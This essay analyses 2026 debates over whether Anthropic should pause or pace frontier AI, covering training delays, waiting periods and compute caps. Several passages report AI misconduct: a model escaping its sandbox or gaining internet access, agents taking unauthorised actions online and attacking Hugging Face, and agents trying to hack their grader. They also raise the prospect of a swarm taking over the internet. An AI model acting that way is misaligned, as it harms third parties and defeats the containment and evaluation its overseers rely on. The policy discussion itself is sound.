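Anthropic could stay in business by selling Claude even if it stopped training new models. In the earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause says that companies would stop training new models but could keep running the ones people already use. Under Irving's plan, Anthropic would also have more people working on products. Its revenue would suffer later, as customers moved to better models. Its valuation rose sharply while it held back Mythos, which is weak evidence that investors tolerate some restraint. But they knew that Anthropic had the model and was still training others.

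The effect of Anthropic stopping alone might depend on how investors reacted. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that we should never pause, because AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, since investors are easily scared off. If the post is right about investors, a stop by a newly listed company of Anthropic's size could also make it harder for its rivals to raise money, and so slow the field by much more than Anthropic's lead. But investors might instead move their money to OpenAI. Nobody has good evidence about which would happen.

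Anthropic would lose some influence, but how much depends on where that influence comes from. Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Anthropic could still do that while paused, at least when hiring safety researchers, but it would find it harder to show rivals that a careful company can succeed commercially.

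Anthropic would not have to give up research on advanced models straight away either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was so little to study. On his account, researchers would have plenty to study if a pause began now.

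Some capabilities researchers would probably leave, and they might start another rival, as the Amodeis did when they left OpenAI. However, Samuel Marks says many employees would welcome a slowdown, and they would have work to do under Irving's plan. Every researcher who moved from capabilities to alignment would slow capabilities work and help alignment work, but a researcher who left for OpenAI would take knowledge of Anthropic's methods there.

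### Would anyone notice?

Mowshowitz says that leaving a frontier company and raising the alarm "obviously works". Jacob Coxon's resignation got attention, but it is harder to show that it changed what any company did. In the September essay, Amodei says he changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was improving itself and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He doesn't give resignations as a reason. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support work on pacing, which they could do without leaving.

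A company quitting would send a much stronger signal than one person quitting. Businesses rarely give up billions of dollars because their product might kill everyone, and one forum writer argued that doing so would frighten staff at other companies, and their friends, into taking the danger seriously. Stopping quietly might do very little. Another forum writer, a machine-learning specialist, had given up capabilities work about ten years earlier and still could not tell whether it had made any difference.

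Foreign governments are an important audience for a pause. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the concern is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's plan resembles Irving's on a larger scale. A pause by the United States would be much better evidence of American intentions than a pause by Anthropic, which Chinese officials might dismiss as a business decision.

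Outsiders would also need to know that Anthropic had really stopped. The commenter in the older debate who doubted lone halts said such a halt is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. Embedded evaluators such as METR's could provide some of that assurance, but they could not remove the advantage to other developers.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

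The closest thing to a test came in August 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause covered only some training runs (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement.

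About two weeks later Anthropic paused some of its own reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acted after its own agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed. OpenAI's example may have made the decision easier, or Anthropic might have made it anyway. If OpenAI had promised to stay paused for as long as a competitor joined it, its managers would have had to decide whether Anthropic's partial pause counted, which is the difficulty Irving describes.

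OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It then resumed with tighter controls.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for a couple of weeks, assign people to safety work, and remain at the frontier. They are weak evidence about a stop lasting months, which would give customers and staff more reason to leave. OpenAI was also fixing faults in its own systems, and it did not make resuming work conditional on what anyone else did. A rival could learn from the incidents that it should check its own sandboxes without concluding that everyone should slow down.

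### How likely would others have to be to follow?

In the discussion of Amodei's November essay, a commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that if AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when a company builds it quickly, and only 60 per cent when anyone else does, then that company would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

The conclusion depends on how likely others are to follow. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that Anthropic has a 30 per cent chance of building the decisive system. Suppose also that a three-month stop would cut that chance to 20 per cent, and that a coordinated pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent. Only the earlier figures of 80 and 60 are the commenter's guesses, and the rest are illustrations.

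| What Anthropic does | Chance of a good outcome if nobody follows | If others join a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 66% | Not applicable |
| Stops for good | 60% | 90% |
| Stops for three months, then resumes | 64% | 90% |

If a coordinated pause would not happen without Anthropic's example, a permanent stop is worthwhile when others are more than 20 per cent likely to follow. For Irving's temporary version, the threshold is only about 8 per cent, because a failed temporary stop loses much less. If a coordinated pause already had a 10 per cent chance, a permanent stop would have to raise that chance to 28 per cent to be worthwhile, and a temporary one would have to raise it to 17 per cent.

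The safety gap matters just as much. If AI built by Anthropic had a 63 per cent chance of turning out well instead of 80, even a permanent stop would be worthwhile with as little as a 3 per cent chance that others would follow. The calculation leaves out any time gained if nobody follows, which is a reason to stop, and any good influence Anthropic would lose, which is a reason to carry on.

One forum critic complained that a simple model of this choice assumed a lone pause would make nobody else more likely to stop. That assumption determines the model's answer. But there is reason to expect that the effect would be small. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even though their leaders now ask for one.

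### Where the sides agree

Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and his second is for the most careful companies to agree on one among themselves. Irving wants a lone pause to grow into a wider one. Mowshowitz also puts a global pause first and says his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they may seem.

Some people at Anthropic share part of this view. Joe Carlsmith, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), lists the ability to restrain AI's capabilities when necessary as one of three things safe development depends on. Amodei still opposes a pause, but wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without companies losing their commercial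 advantage.

The agreement is only partial. Decker sees less urgency because he thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. The post that warned about investment treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the fear of never building it is misplaced, because such a useful technology is unlikely to be forgotten and stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much.

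Alexander's second choice also faces a practical obstacle. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Anthropic could begin Irving's version, a lone stop, without permission from OpenAI, Google or the government.

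## Do Anthropic's calls to slow down in 2026 meet the criticism?

During 2026 Anthropic moved towards *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, rather than stopping frontier development unilaterally. By December it had let outside evaluators work inside the company, postponed one large training run, and adopted a short trial version of a speed limit that Amodei wants Congress to impose on all developers. Most of his other proposals depend on governments or rivals acting too.

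### From a warning to a delay

In June, Anthropic's framework for federal rules presented self-improving AI as a danger for lawmakers to address. In an essay that month, Amodei said that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. By his own account, he became convinced only in the few months before September that AI itself had to slow down.

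Then, in late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Lifland and colleagues quote its request that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This request is modest because it seeks the means to slow AI down later, not a slowdown. Someone who thought the current pace was fine could have signed it as a precaution, and signing committed neither the employees nor their companies to anything.

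Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, less than eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable. He wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him because OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

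Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI also needed to pace the frontier and would bring in evaluators with the same access (reprinted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk also responded favourably. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence later advocated similar measures across the industry, and the administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

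On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did not attribute the delay to any incident. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The company also said it would move more than 100 technical staff to safety work and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

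Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours later. They said OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. They also wanted limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level.

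Amodei asked Congress for much more than Anthropic had adopted. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and auditors would stage cyberattacks to see how well companies protect the models from theft. Embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would become compulsory. The government could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

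Amodei also changed his position on state laws. Six weeks after the leak of a draft bill that would have overridden many of them, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Under his proposal, states could go further in most areas, and companies that followed the federal rules would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz, who had called the leaked draft unacceptable, strongly agreed on both points.

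### How the measures work

Embedded evaluators make it possible to check whether a company is keeping its other promises, though they don't slow anything down themselves. In the September plan, they would confirm that the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

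The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a range of activities, from using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to having models build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to reach that last point. Under his proposal, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

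Suppose a new model would let researchers work twice as fast, but they have to wait 60 days to use it. In that time they do 60 days' worth of work at the old speed, when the new model would have let them do 120. Making up the difference takes 30 days at the new speed, so the wait sets them back 30 days. If the new model makes research only 20 per cent faster, the wait sets them back ten days. Waiting for each later model adds a further delay, so the total over several generations can exceed 60 days.

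Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier. A company that improves its models in many small steps might argue that none of them does. Amodei called the wait an experiment and acknowledged that it is much shorter than he wants the law to require, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). He argued that even two weeks gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one.

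The delay to pretraining is meant to give Anthropic time to fix security weaknesses, set up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and clean up its training data and exercises. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own to make its models harder to steal. But TechCrunch noted that Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

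### How much time would they gain?

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could take over AI research to estimate how far each measure would delay two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define full automation of AI research roughly as the point where a company would rather have AI do all its research than have the world's best human team do it without AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

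| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The six-week delay to pretraining gains much less time. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because it happens once and Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The estimate also covers only the postponed training run, not any time gained by moving staff to safety work.

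Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain, and gives the median of a wide range of outcomes. He also made the generous assumption that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. Gould and Bostock's results broadly agree with his but don't independently confirm them, since they come from the same group's model.

One of the AI Futures model's main assumptions is that AI quickly gets better at judging research, by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Another forum writer, ronbodkin (2026), argues in *AI Takeoff* that some of this judgement will improve much more slowly, because it is hard to measure whether a promising result has real value outside the tests. If that part improves by half a standard deviation instead, the projected date for automating nearly all white-collar work moves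 from June 2027 to February 2029. If new models speed up research less than the AI Futures Project assumes, withholding them would also cause a shorter delay, so the delays in the table could be too long.

The group's own forecast makes the delays look short. After METR's report on Anthropic, all of the group's forecasters expected AI research to be fully automated in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

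Gould and Bostock point out that the waiting period would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In their results, a 14-day wait gains about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait gains 2.1. At the lower rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months, or longer if the rate keeps falling. An agency with the power Amodei proposes could require a wait that long, but the one he suggests starting with would gain only about a third of a year.

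Limiting computing power might gain more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, that auditors check the figures, and that companies then devote far less computing power to capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, this research initially uses 64 per cent of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the takeoff in AI research by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

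Lifland also favours such limits, though in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) he judges a cap to be only about as good as a waiting period or a little better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, but a waiting period has more effect in the long run. He was partly responding to Evan Hubinger, who would rather block the internal use of new models than move computing power elsewhere.

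All these delays matter less if only one company adopts the measure. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic and doesn't wait, it may reach a milestone only a few weeks later than Anthropic would have without the delay. Anthropic's trial could still be worthwhile as practice for a rule that covers every company, a benefit Lifland mentions.

### A sacrifice, or a convenient gap?

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, while Lifland's estimate was two or three days. Both can be right, because Amodei was describing how much of its commercial lead Anthropic might lose, and Lifland was estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive.

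Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. In the discussion StanislavKrym opened on LessWrong, one asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the next six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end about when the new Congress took office, and suspected a ploy. Someone else replied that if Anthropic were using a public announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could check this directly, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

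RogerDearnaley, who defended the decision in that discussion, thought that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much. He also thought the American companies had become less worried about Chinese competitors because they had made their models harder to copy. If he was right, Anthropic chose a moment when slowing down would hurt its competitive position less than usual. That makes the delay a weaker test of its principles but no less useful for security.

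Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, despite Roberto Tallarita's warning about how investors would react to costly safety decisions. A single day's rise may have other causes, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much. They might expect a longer delay, one that would satisfy Anthropic's critics, to cost more.

### Who should set the pace?

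Lifland considers the November essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks the government should be able to block models. Amodei wants a clear procedure that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replies that nobody yet knows how to assess these risks well enough to avoid disputed judgements, but he would still rather have the government make those judgements than let companies assess the dangers of their own work.

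Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to the strategy. As he summarizes it, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and it leads rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade if the best safety practices are "still woefully inadequate", especially because a company can also influence its rivals from second place.

Others object to Anthropic having so much say. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei in September that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks,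 but Karpf replied that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

The second essay partly answers Karpf's objection about penalties, since Amodei now wants a law that requires evaluators and lets the government block models. Until that law exists, Anthropic decides what its evaluators can see and what happens when they find a problem. Karpf's complaint about the share sale still stands, because Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading.

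### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and that people can build it safely.

The first reason is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weaker against a modest slowdown. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips can do the work of extra researchers, so the United States could slow down and still be able to move faster later. The argument would be weaker if controls on chip exports failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. Amodei himself wrote that America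 has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland wants a pause and a deal with China because even a large advantage in chips might not allow the many years of slowdown he thinks are needed. Amodei included global coordination in his September plan, but Lifland notes that the second essay mentions it only sparingly. In that essay, Amodei seems to think that slowing down at home could make the risk very small.

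The benefits of AI don't settle the question either, because Amodei already accepts that medical advances might come a year or two later in exchange for greater safety. He and his critics disagree about how much delay is worthwhile, and the answer depends on his third reason. If researchers could learn to control superintelligence within a year or two, the pacing he wants might be enough, but Lifland does not think they are that close, even with AI helping them.

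Amodei also calls a pause infeasible, but that claim is harder to defend than it was in January. Since then, the heads of rival companies have endorsed pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed major training runs. The delays lasted weeks, so they don't prove that a pause of several years would hold. But Amodei calls for evaluators, testing agencies and a power to block training, which are much of what a government would need to enforce a pause. If those are feasible, the main obstacle to a longer pause is getting governments to agree to it.

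### Which of the criticisms do these steps answer?

The steps most directly address the charge that Anthropic is racing towards recursive self-improvement. Amodei now says companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all", and he has proposed a rule that would slow it down. But Anthropic's own version of the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and Anthropic would still use Claude to speed up its work.

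They also partly answer the complaint that the company loosens every rule that might slow it down. In February it said it could not follow the industry's safeguards alone, but in November it accepted a delay and a waiting period without requiring rivals to do the same. Its position on state laws is a clear improvement on the leaked draft. However, Amodei says only that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. The company can end the 14-day trial at any time, and will itself decide in January whether its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining.

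Moving more than 100 people from capabilities to safety is a useful answer to critics who say that Anthropic draws worried researchers into dangerous work. The people moved make up only about 2 per cent of its employees, but they come from the technical teams that advance frontier capabilities, so the effect on research could be larger than that share suggests. The evaluators should also make it easier to tell whether Anthropic deserves its reputation. The announcements may strengthen that reputation and so help the company recruit.

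Anthropic's calls to slow down leave the two oldest criticisms largely unanswered. A slower pace now cannot undo any acceleration that Anthropic caused by entering the race, and Amodei still thinks the company's record validates its strategy, despite what he calls many mistakes. The new commitments also don't revive the idea that Anthropic would stay behind the public frontier. The 14-day wait limits how soon its researchers can use a model that is ahead of the field, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from building or selling one.
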